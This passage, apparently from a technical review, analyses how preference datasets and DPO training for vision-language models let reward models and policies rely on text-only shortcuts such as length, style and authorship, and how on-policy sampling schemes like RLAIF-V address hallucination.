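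The training sets contained about 79,000 instructions from VLFeedback, 16,000 from POVID and 5,000 from RLHF-V. The test sets contained another 1,000 instructions from VLFeedback and 400 from each of the others, and no image appeared in both training and test. The researchers then removed the images from the training sets, the test sets, or both. The table gives reward accuracy on the test pairs, in percent.

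| Images in training | Images in test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

A reward model that never received images did almost as well as one that always did. On RLHF-V, the difference was 1.5 points, or six pairs out of 400, which could be due to chance. On POVID, the model without images got two pairs wrong and the model with images got none wrong. Both models were tested on new pairs about new images, so memorizing the training answers can't explain the result.

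The bottom row gives more direct evidence about shortcuts. When reward models trained with images were tested without them, accuracy fell by 4.6 points on VLFeedback, 1.2 on POVID and 2.7 on RLHF-V, and the models still ranked most pairs correctly. If they had learned to rely on the images even where the text was enough, their accuracy would have collapsed. If anything, this test understates how much the text contributed, since a model trained with images may handle their absence badly.

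A reward model without images matched GPT-4V's preferences in VLFeedback on 85.4 percent of pairs, more often than people who could see the images. When VLFeedback's developers asked people to compare 200 pairs of answers, the people agreed with GPT-4V on 76 percent and with each other on 76 percent. The 85.4 and 76 percent figures come from different samples of pairs, so the comparison is rough. But a model that can't see the images is unlikely to judge accuracy better than people who can. More likely, it learned GPT-4V's preferences about text, which people don't share.

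The RLHF-V dataset that Yu and colleagues described has 1,400 prompts with answers from a single model, Muffin. Amirloo and colleagues note that the later public release has 5,700 examples from more varied sources, and the number of instructions in the experiment matches that release. So the 85.5 percent result doesn't test the original 1,400 examples, though it still counts against the claim that segment-level correction keeps shallow bias out.

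### Testing on a different dataset

If the reward models had learned to recognize accurate descriptions, they should have kept most of that ability on pairs from another dataset. Li and colleagues tested every model on all three. These results are for models that had images in both training and test:

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
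| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The models averaged 91.4 percent accuracy on held-out pairs from their own training dataset and 68.1 percent on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID dropped the most, from a perfect score on its own data to slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The model trained on VLFeedback, however, scored higher on POVID than on its own test set. This means POVID's pairs are easy to rank, but what the model learned from them transferred poorly to the other datasets.

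The reward model trained on VLFeedback also succeeds on POVID, which is evidence against length as the main cue. Preferred answers are usually longer in VLFeedback and usually shorter in POVID, so a model that relied mostly on word count would have failed on POVID. The model must have learned something that the two datasets share, either a way of checking the image or a textual trait other than length.

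VLFeedback was by far the largest of the three datasets, so Li and colleagues also trained on random subsets of it. With only 3,000 instructions, average accuracy on the other two datasets was 78.8 percent, compared with 79.3 percent with all 79,000. Training on POVID's 16,000 instructions gave 53.9 percent. The comparison isn't quite even, because each VLFeedback instruction comes with four answers, and so up to six pairs, while POVID has one pair per instruction. Still, using 26 times as many VLFeedback instructions made almost no difference, so size is unlikely to explain POVID's poor transfer.

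Reward models trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V whether they had two, four or eight billion parameters. The researchers also let the models divide each image into more sub-images, which gives them finer visual detail. This generally improved accuracy on other datasets, but raising the maximum from six sub-images to 12 barely reduced the models' dependence on text, by the measure described next.

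### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

Accuracy can fall on new data for many reasons. The three datasets draw on different instructions, and the people and models that labeled them may have applied different standards. VLFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness and ethics, for instance, while RLHF-V's annotators corrected factual errors. Li and colleagues therefore needed to measure how much of the fall came from text-only cues that no longer worked.

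Their measure, Shortcut-Failure Degradation, uses two reward models trained on the same dataset from the same starting weights, one with images and one without. The model without images ranks the pairs of a different dataset, which splits them into those where the text cues still give the right answer and those where they fail. The degradation is the accuracy of the model with images on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. If that model ranked 85 percent of pairs correctly where the cues worked and 45 percent where they failed, the degradation would be 40 points.

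A model that judged answers by the image should do about equally well on both groups. The degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data and averaged 39.5. The models with images therefore tended to fail on the same pairs as the models without them, and the reward scores of the two kinds of model were also correlated.

Some degradation would appear even without a shared shortcut, because wrong labels make both models look mistaken on the same pairs. The 76 percent agreement between people on VLFeedback would imply that roughly 15 percent of labels are wrong. At that rate, if the model without images recovers the true preference in 70 percent of pairs and the model with images does so in 80 percent, with independent errors, the degradation is about 13 points. That is close to the lowest value in the experiment but far below the average, so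 wrong labels alone probably don't explain most of the effect. Pairs that are hard for any model would add to the degradation, and the measure can't separate them from pairs on which a shortcut fails.

Li and colleagues propose as a remedy a training method whose weights come from the same comparison between a model with images and one without.

### What the text-only models had learned

Length explains rather little of the text-only accuracy. Always choosing the longer answer would be right on 59.8 percent of VLFeedback's pairs and 67.8 percent of RLHF-V's, and always choosing the shorter one would be right on at most 68.5 percent of POVID's. The reward models without images were right on 85.4, 85.5 and 99.5 percent of the pairs in VLFeedback, RLHF-V and POVID, respectively.

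To check this, Li and colleagues removed pairs from each test set until preferred and rejected answers were evenly matched in length. The accuracy of the text-only reward models dropped slightly but stayed high. Balancing lengths in a dataset would therefore leave most of these cues in place.

The researchers found one of POVID's remaining cues by reading the pairs. When GPT-4V injected an error into a short answer, it often added descriptive detail that the question hadn't asked for. If the question was what colour a bus is, the preferred answer might be "The bus is red" and the rejected answer "The bus is blue, with several passengers waiting beside it." The reward models learned to associate the extra detail with bad answers. When the researchers slightly edited both answers in such a pair, neither the model with images nor the one without scored the right answer higher.

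This single constructed example doesn't establish how often the models relied on such detail, but the length statistics fit the explanation. Among POVID's short answers, Wadhawan and colleagues found the preferred one longer in only 10 percent of pairs. In the other 90 percent, the rejected answer was about 10 tokens longer on average, enough for an extra clause.

A text-only model can detect some errors because they are implausible, regardless of style. If an editor changes the colour of a banana from yellow to blue, a reader can guess which description is false without seeing the image, and the guess would be just as good in another dataset. High text-only accuracy may therefore partly reflect knowledge of the world, and could occur even if the two answers in each pair were perfectly matched in length and style.

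The poor transfer from POVID suggests that plausibility was not the only cue there, since general knowledge about bananas should also help on other data. But a reward model that learned from POVID to prefer the more plausible answer could rank RLHF-V's pairs wrongly without having learned anything about style. An error that an editor inserts on purpose may be less plausible than the truth, while an error that a model makes spontaneously is often more plausible than the truth, like the fork beside the broccoli. However, many of POVID's errors are plausible too, since the prompt suggested objects that commonly appear in such scenes, as a fishing pole might in a scene of a man in a small boat.

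The distinction matters less for training than for repairing a dataset. A model that rejects the blue banana from general knowledge gets the pair right without needing the picture, and it will go wrong when shown a banana painted blue. When repairing a dataset, however, matching the length and style of the answers would not remove implausible errors.

### From reward models to DPO policies

Li and colleagues trained reward models, and a DPO policy may use the same cues to a different extent. A reward model only outputs one number for a finished answer, while a DPO policy can increase its reward only by changing the probabilities of tokens it also uses to write its own answers. High text-only accuracy therefore shows that the data contains a cue, but not how much DPO uses it. Xie and colleagues found that text accounted for about 40 percent of the change.

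The earlier formula for the average gradient weight, $2q(1-q)$ for a cue that is right in a share $q$ of pairs, gives a rough estimate of how much weight would remain on each dataset. If a policy used only length, 86 percent of the original weight would remain on POVID, 96 percent on VLFeedback and 87 percent on RLHF-V. If it could use every cue the text-only reward models learned, about half would remain on VLFeedback and RLHF-V, and only 2 percent on POVID. These figures are best used to compare the datasets, because the formula assumes that the cue shifts every margin by the same amount, which real cues don't do.

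When Wadhawan and colleagues trained policies with DPO on POVID, reward accuracy quickly reached 100 percent. On VaPR, where the two answers in each pair are much more alike, it rose gradually and did not plateau at 100 percent. The researchers take the rapid rise on POVID as a sign that the policy was fitting differences in length and style. Memorization may have contributed, because they trained for five epochs, but a reward model also reached 100 percent accuracy on POVID pairs it had never seen.

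Some DPO experiments point the other way, or at least show that a policy learns more than the most obvious cues. VLFeedback compares three kinds of labels for DPO training on Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model. The first kind followed GPT-4V's ratings, the second always preferred the longest answer, and the third always preferred the answer GPT-4V had written. The base model scored 1,439 on the perception tasks of MME, a broad benchmark for vision-language models. Training on the ratings raised the score to 1,540, while preferring the longest answer lowered it to 1,334 and preferring GPT-4V's answer lowered it to 1,210.

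If the model had learned from the ratings only to write at length or to imitate GPT-4V, the first run should have produced similar results to the other two. The ratings evidently contained more information than that, but the model may not have needed the images to learn it, since a reward model could predict most of the same ratings from text. The experiment does show how much damage a cue can do when it replaces the label.

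POVID produced good benchmark results in its developers' tests. Zhou and colleagues used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B on several datasets and measured hallucination with CHAIR for captions and POPE for yes-or-no questions. The POVID row below covers only the pairs that GPT-4V made. The full method adds a stage in which the model generates more rejected text from noisy images.

| Training data | CHAIR, response level (lower is better) | CHAIR, object level (lower is better) | POPE (higher is better) |
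|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.9 |
| VLFeedback | 56.3 | 11.4 | 83.7 |
| RLHF-V | 44.6 | 7.9 | 86.2 |
| POVID | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.0 |

The dataset whose preferred answers can be identified almost perfectly from text alone gave the largest reduction in caption hallucination. This may be because the policy learned to leave out the kind of embellishment GPT-4V had added to the rejected answers. That would make captions shorter and plainer, which can improve CHAIR scores but not POPE scores, and the POPE gain was only 0.1 points.

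The policy could also have become more careful about the objects it mentions without getting better at answering direct questions about them, so the two benchmarks aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing caption length and coverage before and after training would help. A plainer caption may still be an improvement for users who want fewer false statements, but it differs from the improvement that preference training on images is meant to produce, and it could disappear when someone asks for a detailed description.

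## What happens when an answer comes from another model

In most of the pairs in POVID, HA-DPO, RLHF-V and VLFeedback, a person or another model wrote at least part of one answer. The model being trained can then use the difference in authorship to tell the answers apart without the image, just as it can use a difference in length. An answer from another source is also usually improbable under the model being trained, which may make it hard for the model to learn. Most papers measure only the combined result of these two effects.

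Either effect can occur without the other. If GPT-4V writes both answers in a pair, authorship doesn't distinguish them, but both may be improbable under the model being trained. POVID takes its preferred answers from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, so LLaVA already gives them fairly high probability, but the details GPT-4V added to the rejected versions still distinguish them from the preferred ones.

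### Authorship as a cue

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers a reason why authorship may be easy to learn. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small text-only models on one kind of answer at a time and recorded how the probabilities of other kinds changed. Answers written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another, even when their meanings were very different. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a language model's characteristic idioms act as a "fingerprint". If so, a DPO update that makes GPT-4V's description of a bus more likely will also make its description of a kitchen more likely, and this effect will accumulate over thousands of updates, whereas learning that the bus is red does not help the model describe the kitchen.

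HA-DPO roughly shows what happens when the authorship cue is weaker but the answers are still off-policy, because GPT-4 reworded both answers. Yang and colleagues retested the released 7-billion-parameter model. Its hallucination rate on AMBER was 35.6 percent, against 34.7 for the model without HA-DPO training, and its response-level score on Object HalBench was 54.0, against 55.7. Weakening the cue was evidently not enough to make the training work. This could be because the answers were improbable under the model, or because GPT-4 made mistakes in its corrections, since it worked from text annotations and not from the images.

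### The KL penalty on improbable answers

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly teach an improbable answer at all. They begin with the KL divergence that the objective behind DPO penalizes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

If the policy gives an answer a positive probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, the ratio of the two grows without limit, and so does the divergence. No finite reward can make up for an infinite penalty, so Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on this objective can never learn a strictly off-policy answer.

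Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025; not the RLHF-V group) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. The best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model, so if the weights are bounded, an answer's probability under the best policy approaches zero as its probability under the reference model does.

Both arguments hold only in the limit where the reference model gives an answer zero probability. A language model's softmax gives every answer a probability above zero, so the penalty is finite. Suppose the reference model gives an answer probability $e^{-100}$. A policy that gives this answer half the time has a KL divergence of at least 49 nats, which is a penalty of 4.9 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. If the answer's reward is 10 higher than that of every other answer, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is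 $e^{100}$ times larger for it, and the best policy gives it half the time. A lead of 10 is large, since under the Bradley-Terry model it means winning 99.995 percent of comparisons. But most preference datasets label each pair only once, and with a single label the DPO loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so a policy can still learn off-policy answers.

A probability of $e^{-100}$ isn't unusual. A 200-token answer sampled from the model itself has that probability if its tokens average a log probability of −0.5, so the argument would also apply to the model's own long answers. It makes more sense for individual words. If a model outputs "six" where the truth is "four", the relevant probability is that of "four" at that point, not that of the entire answer.

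During training, DPO also measures only how far the two answers' log probabilities have moved, not the KL divergence. Raising an answer's probability from $e^{-150}$ to $e^{-120}$ gives the same implicit reward as raising one from $e^{-30}$ to nearly 1, even though only the second change would noticeably affect what users see.

### A gradient weight that shrinks too early

Yang and colleagues also argue that training on an improbable preferred answer quickly raises its implicit reward, which drives the pair's gradient weight towards zero. By the time the pair has almost no influence on training, the answer is much more probable than it was at the start but still too improbable for the model to generate.

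The softmax gradient supports the claim that the reward rises quickly. When training raises a token of probability $p$, the gradient on its logit is proportional to $1-p$. This gradient is about ten times larger for a token at 1 percent than for one at 90 percent, so answers full of improbable tokens gain log probability faster than answers the model might have written.

Suppose GPT-4V's corrected answer has 100 tokens with an average log probability of −1.5, which is a geometric mean of 22 percent per token. A gain of 30 nats over the whole answer raises that mean to 30 percent. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then 3 and the gradient weight has fallen to 0.047. Suppose also that the correction is the single word "four", which the model initially gave a probability of 1 percent. If all 100 tokens share the gain equally, the probability of "four" rises only to about 1.3 percent. Raising it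 to 50 percent would take fewer than 5 of the 30 nats if they all went to that word.

The two effects of off-policy answers therefore reinforce each other. GPT-4V's phrasing recurs across the dataset, so many pairs push its probability in the same direction, and the resulting margin drives the gradient weight towards zero before the model has learned the correction. Length differences between on-policy answers can have the same effect. But the model might already give the preferred answer in an on-policy pair, so a modest increase in that answer's probability affects what the model writes.

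The weight of a pair also depends on what the model has learned from other pairs. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) scored how useful each of 4,134 reasoning pairs was to a language model after 50, 150 and 250 training steps. The rank correlation between early and late scores was below 0.5. Some pairs had gone from informative to saturated, so knowing where an answer came from isn't enough to predict how much the model will learn from a pair.

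### The test on 200 revised answers

Yang and colleagues tested their argument on 200 answers that GPT-4V had substantially revised. They computed each answer's average log probability per token before and after training. Plain DPO barely changed the distribution of these averages, but fine-tuning the model on the revised answers and then applying their version of DPO shifted it clearly upwards.

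They also measured the KL divergence between pairs of models at each token of the revised answers:

| Comparison | Mean per token, 7B | Mean per token, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, compared with the base model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, compared with the base model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| DPO after fine-tuning, compared with the fine-tuned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| DPO after fine-tuning, compared with the base model | 0.371 | 0.261 |

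Plain DPO moved the model 0.039 from its starting point, while a supervised step followed by DPO moved it 0.371. Yang and colleagues take this gap as evidence that plain DPO cannot bridge the distance to off-policy answers, but the supervised step accounts for nearly all of the 0.371. If improbable answers had kept plain DPO close to its starting point, DPO should have moved the model further once the supervised step had made the revised answers probable. It moved the model slightly less, by 0.025. The learning rate may partly explain why the supervised step moved the model so much further than DPO did, since it peaked at 0.00002 for the supervised step and 0.000001 for DPO.

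A small average KL divergence can also occur with a large margin. For small changes, a KL divergence of 0.039 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.28 nats in a token's log probability. If those changes all went in the same direction over 100 tokens, they would add up to about 28 nats and a margin of 2.8. A plot of per-token averages would hardly show this. The test result is therefore consistent with a gradient weight that shrinks early, but it would look much the same if DPO had learned slowly.

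DPO also does not have to raise the preferred answer's probability, because it can widen the margin by lowering the rejected answer's probability faster. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found that the log probabilities of both answers gradually fell during DPO on code, while supervised fine-tuning did not lower the preferred answer's log probability. Something similar may have happened to Yang and colleagues' model. Its hallucination rate on AMBER still fell from 34.7 to 22.6 percent without the supervised step, so the model improved without learning to reproduce corrected answers.

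The test does show that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model text that DPO leaves improbable. Unlike DPO, supervised training doesn't shrink its updates as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), models trained on a stronger model's text assigned that text steadily higher probability, though mostly still lower than the stronger model did.

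### What one training step does to a hallucinated word

Yu, Xu and colleagues consider a single token, where a model's most probable next word is a hallucination and off-policy training raises the probability of another word, the target. They claim that this step cannot narrow the hallucinated word's lead over any correct word other than the target. The target itself can overtake the hallucinated word.

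We can check this with the example of the four planes. Suppose the model has written "There are" and has four possible next words. "Six" is its hallucination, "four" is the target, "several" is also true, and "nine" is an error that GPT-4V might insert into a rejected answer. The table shows each word's probability, in percent, after one gradient step of size one on the words' scores.

| Training step | "six" | "several" | "four" | "nine" |
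|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Raise "four" | 40 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Lower "nine" | 71 | 21 | 7 | 1 |
| Raise "four" and lower "nine" | 53 | 22 | 24 | 2 |
| Raise "four" and lower "six" | 28 | 32 | 34 | 6 |

Raising "four" alone, the case the proof covers, cuts the lead of "six" over "several" from 35 points to 16, so the claim is wrong as stated. The error is in the last line of the proof, where Yu, Xu and colleagues subtract a quantity they just showed to be zero or positive and conclude that the lead cannot shrink, when the equations show that it cannot grow.

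A weaker version of the claim still holds. With reasonably small steps, training on one correct wording doesn't raise other correct wordings above the hallucination. As the probabilities of "six" and "several" get closer, the step affects them more equally, so "six" never falls below "several". But this matters less than it seems, because the target itself can still rise. A second step of the same size would raise "four" to 54 percent and lower "six" to 24 percent.

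The proof also doesn't depend on who wrote the target. It covers a single supervised step, with no rejected answer, in a model where only the last layer changes. In the table, the rejected word makes the difference. When the rejected answer contains "nine", DPO leaves "six" 2.4 times as probable as "several", just as before. When it contains the model's own error, "six", that word becomes less probable than both correct words in one step.

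For reducing hallucination, it may therefore matter more that the rejected answer is on-policy than that the preferred one is. Pairs made by correcting the model's own answers have an on-policy rejected answer, while pairs with injected errors usually don't. Yang and colleagues criticize POVID for the same reason, saying that training on it doesn't directly lower the probability of errors the model makes on its own.

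### The squeezing effect

In the table, lowering only "nine" reduces its probability by 4 points but raises that of "six" by 11, and both correct words become less likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Lowering a word's probability raises the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable word gains the most. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the rejected label always loses probability and the most probable other label always gains. The effect is generally stronger when the model is already very confident and when the rejected label was already improbable.

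The problem is therefore worst when the rejected answer is improbable. If the model's most probable word is a hallucination, lowering the probability of a rare error can make that hallucination more likely.

Full DPO also raises the preferred answer, and this can cancel the effect. Where the two answers have shared every word so far, raising one answer's next word and lowering the other's put equal and opposite pushes on all other words. This is why "six" doesn't gain in the table when DPO both raises "four" and lowers "nine". Once the answers diverge, which happens almost immediately when different models write them independently, the model is predicting the next word after two different texts, and the pushes no longer cancel exactly.

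Ren and Sutherland tested for the effect by training text-only models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. The probabilities of all the kinds of answers they tracked fell, including the preferred and rejected answers and rewordings of both. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answers. Summed over the answer, this rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data, faster than supervised fine-tuning raised the log probability of the preferred answers, which went from −130 to −90.

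They then tried making the rejected answers more probable before DPO. One group of models had supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred answers, as usual, and the other on both the preferred and the rejected answers. Before DPO, ChatGPT, acting as a judge, preferred the second group's answers in only 47 percent of comparisons, as we would expect from models trained on bad answers. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them in 69 percent of comparisons and Claude, a second judge, in 60 percent. Both groups used the same pairs in DPO, so any authorship cue was the same too. The experiment is therefore unusually good evidence that the improbability of rejected answers is harmful in itself, although the second group also saw more text during fine-tuning.

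None of these models took images. In a vision-language model, whether squeezing strengthens hallucinations depends on how often the model's most likely token is wrong. If the model is usually right about the picture, squeezing could make correct descriptions more likely.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, apply the idea to vision-language models. They argue that DPO's gradient weight shrinks too slowly to prevent squeezing. When the model gives a pair's correct ranking a probability of 80 to 99 percent, the weight is still 0.2 to 0.01, which keeps pushing down a rejected answer that is already improbable. Yang and colleagues' complaint that the weight shrinks too quickly can also be true, because the same weight multiplies the push on both answers. It can be too small to teach the preferred answer and still large enough to cause squeezing over many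 steps.

Their results offer limited support. On NoCaps, an image-captioning benchmark, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 120.4 after supervised fine-tuning, 118.9 after plain DPO and 123.6 with their method, which reduces how much training lowers the probability of rejected answers that are already improbable. The method also changes supervised fine-tuning and takes most rejected answers from the model itself, so the gain could have several causes. The scores measure agreement with human captions, not hallucination.

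### What an off-policy round taught

Yu, Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 in two rounds. The first was partly off-policy because the preferred answers were the datasets' reference answers, while the rejected ones were the model's own hallucinated answers. The table shows how the first round affected the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Before | After the off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
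| Object HalBench, response level (lower is better) | 55.00 | 48.67 |
| Object HalBench, object level (lower is better) | 16.02 | 14.55 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (lower is better) | 61% | 50% |
| MMHal-Bench score out of six (higher is better) | 2.01 | 2.53 |

On Object HalBench's 300 images, the response-level change amounts to 19 fewer descriptions with a hallucinated object. The change in style was more obvious. Yu, Xu and colleagues report that answers became significantly longer, which was the main purpose of the round. The longer answers probably hide some improvement, but the object-level score, which is less sensitive to length, improved by only 9 percent in relative terms.

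This outcome counts against the claim that DPO can't learn from off-policy answers, because the model did learn something about the reference answers. It mainly learned a property that thousands of them share, as we would expect if authorship is easy to learn and individual corrections are hard to learn.

However, DPO may not have caused the longer answers. In the first round, the researchers also included a supervised term, partly to encourage length, that directly raised the probability of the reference answers. They set $\beta$ to 0.5, so a log-ratio difference of only 6 nats was enough to bring a pair's gradient weight in DPO below 0.05, while the supervised term kept its full strength throughout.

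When training continued with off-policy data in the second round, one of the example answers became repetitive. Ren and Sutherland predict repetition from the squeezing effect, since a model tends to repeat phrases as it concentrates probability on its most likely tokens, but a single example is weak evidence. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a second round with off-policy preferred answers still lowered the response-level score from 48.67 to 24.33, though on-policy preferred answers lowered it further.

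### Corrected answers that reduced hallucination

HSA-DPO uses off-policy preferred answers and does not perform poorly, which suggests that such answers are not the main obstacle. It trains on about 8,000 pairs in which an AI system found the errors in a model's answers and corrected them. Yang and colleagues compare it with their own method and with RLHF-V, whose corrections came from people. All three start from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

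| Model | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 51.9% | 52% |
| RLHF-V | 25.1% | 46.1% | 49% |
| HSA-DPO | 13.4% | 47.3% | 48% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 12.8% | 48.3% | 39% |

HSA-DPO reduced the hallucination rate on AMBER by more than half. It came within 0.6 points of a method designed to make corrected answers on-policy, a difference of about six responses on AMBER's 1,004 images. Both methods also lost some coverage, by similar amounts, so part of each improvement came from mentioning less.

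The comparison has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues did not retest HSA-DPO but took its figures from the method's own paper, and such figures can vary a good deal between evaluations. For POVID's 7-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues measured an AMBER hallucination rate of 34.3 percent, while Yu, Xu and colleagues list 28.6. HSA-DPO also used more pairs than Yang and colleagues' 4,800. On MMHal-Bench, HSA-DPO did barely better than the untrained model, though the whole gap between it and Yang and colleagues' method comes from nine answers out of 96.

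Even so, RLHF-V, HA-DPO and HSA-DPO all use corrected answers, and their results range from no improvement to a very large one, so having someone else write the preferred answer can't explain the range. HSA-DPO's corrections may have changed so few words that the model already gave the corrected answers a fairly high probability. Or its rejected answers may have contained the kinds of errors the model really makes, so that DPO could directly lower the probability of those errors, as with "six" in the planes example. The AMBER scores alone can't separate these explanations, since the datasets also differ in size and in the accuracy of their corrections.

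## Sampling both answers from the model being trained

Sampling both answers in a pair from the model being trained removes authorship as a cue to which one is preferred. It also means that both are answers the model might actually give. The remaining cues come mainly from how developers decide which sample is better.

### Why two samples share an author and a style

Suppose a model answers the same question about the same picture twice, with the same decoding settings and a different random seed each time. The draws are independent, so the model is exactly as likely to write answer $a$ and then answer $b$ as the other way round. It follows that for any property $f$ of the text, such as its length or its number of adjectives,

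$$P\big(f(y_1) > f(y_2)\big) = P\big(f(y_2) > f(y_1)\big).$$

One answer can still be 40 words long and the other 90, but over many pairs such differences have no consistent direction. A classifier that reads only the text would do no better than chance at telling which answer was sampled first.

Two answers sampled from the same model come from the same distribution, so before labelling, no property of the text can favour one over the other. After labelling, a property of the text can predict which answer is preferred only if it correlates with the score that decides the label. If GPT-4V wrote all the preferred answers, its style would predict the label however good the judge was. Style predicts the label much less when both answers come from one model and the judge ignores style.

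Even with a perfect judge, some text-only cues remain, because some errors can be guessed from the text alone, such as a blue banana or a fork that the model mentions by default. The model can then lower its loss by mentioning forks less often in general, without checking whether the image contains one.

The symmetry also depends on decoding both answers with the same settings, which not every method does. In *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built each SIMA pair from the most probable answer and a random sample so that the two would differ. But if the judge picks the most probable answer more often than the sampled one, any stylistic difference between the two decoding methods becomes a cue.

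### How RLAIF-V scores its samples

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, sample several answers to each question with the same settings and different seeds. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "There are four planes" becomes "Are there four planes?" An open vision-language model, the labeller, answers each question from the image. A claim counts as rejected if the labeller gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", and the answer's score is

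$$S(y) = -n_{\text{rej}}(y),$$

where $n_{\text{rej}}$ is the number of rejected claims. Any two answers to a question with different scores can form a pair, and the researchers kept at most two pairs per question. They trained with DPO on answers to 4,000 questions, drew new samples from the updated model, and did this four times in all.

The scoring matters as much as the sampling. When the labeller rated whole answers, people agreed with only 66.7 percent of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7 percent when it rated single claims. Agreement meant that the preferred answer was at least as good as the rejected one, so even random labels would have been right at least half the time. Both DPO runs used the model's own samples, but with whole-answer ratings the response-level hallucination score on Object HalBench fell only from LLaVA-1.5-7B's initial 54.5 to 53.1, so sampling alone achieved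 almost nothing. With claim-by-claim labels, the score fell to 20.6.

Scoring answers by counting errors reintroduces a length cue, because a longer answer has more chances to make an error. Suppose one sample makes five claims and another makes ten, and the labeller rejects each claim with a probability of 10 percent. The shorter sample then wins 73 percent of the pairs in which the scores differ, although it is no more reliable per claim.

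Yu, Zhang and colleagues anticipated this and dropped pairs whose preferred answer was too short, until the average difference in length was less than one word. That fits the later measurements of RLAIF-V, in which the length differences nearly cancelled. But balancing the whole dataset doesn't balance each type of question. Preferred answers could still be shorter for detailed descriptions and longer for brief questions, and a model can tell the two apart from the question. The researchers also tried scoring answers by the share of claims rejected instead of the number, which would remove the penalty on length but reward padding with safe claims. The number rejected identified the better answer more accurately.

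The count also leaves out true claims, which creates a subtler cue. When two samples are identical except that one mentions a fork, the result depends on the picture. If it has a fork, the scores are tied and the pair never enters the dataset. If it has none, the sample that doesn't mention a fork wins. So if the labeller is right, the preferred answer in every such training pair omits the fork, and a model that never mentioned forks would fit these pairs perfectly. Dropping pairs with short preferred answers limits the problem, because in many of the remaining pairs the better answer is about as detailed as the worse one.

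The full method nevertheless lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination score on Object HalBench from 54.5 to 10.5, slightly better than the 12.6 of its much larger labeller, LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The smaller model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 63.5 to 32.3 percent. OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, labelled its own samples and went from 19.4 to 4.5 on Object HalBench, so the improvement doesn't depend on a stronger labeller.

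### Does shared authorship explain the improvement?

The *RLAIF-V* paper says that sampling both answers under identical conditions eliminates confounding factors such as text style. The symmetry argument supports a weaker claim, that the two answers don't differ consistently in style before the labeller scores them. The paper's evidence is a training experiment, which doesn't measure how well text alone predicts the labels.

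In that experiment, Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in three ways on the questions from the RLHF-V dataset. Lower scores are better on Object HalBench, and higher accuracy is better on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Object HalBench, response level | Object HalBench, object level | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Other models' original answer | 28.5 | 12.3 | 76.4 |
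| Human correction | Own sample | 25.7 | 11.8 | 73.3 |
| Own sample | Own sample | 10.1 | 4.7 | 80.1 |

Replacing the preferred samples with human corrections worsened the response-level score from 10.1 to 25.7, even though the corrections were more accurate. The researchers suggest that the corrections introduced shallow patterns that made learning less efficient. That is plausible, but the corrections were also less probable under LLaVA than its own samples, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

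The top two rows show that using LLaVA's own samples as the rejected answers improved the response-level score by only 2.8 points and lowered AMBER accuracy. This seems to count against the earlier suggestion that an on-policy rejected answer matters more than an on-policy preferred one. But the change also replaced pairs in which the correction shared most of its words with the original, so the two answers now differed in far more than the error. The benefit of targeting LLaVA's own mistakes and the harm from a stronger style cue may have largely offset each other.

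Another experiment in the paper comes closer to separating the effect of sampling both answers from one model from the effect of how likely the trained model is to produce them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues took the pairs that OmniLMM had sampled and labelled in its first round and used them to train four other models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, but not from the one being trained. Hallucination fell in all four models, in some cases by more than it had in OmniLMM. The pairs therefore didn't need to come from the trained model to be useful, which suggests that sampling both answers from the same model accounts for part of the benefit. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated far more than OmniLMM to begin with and had more room to improve, which makes the larger improvements less surprising.

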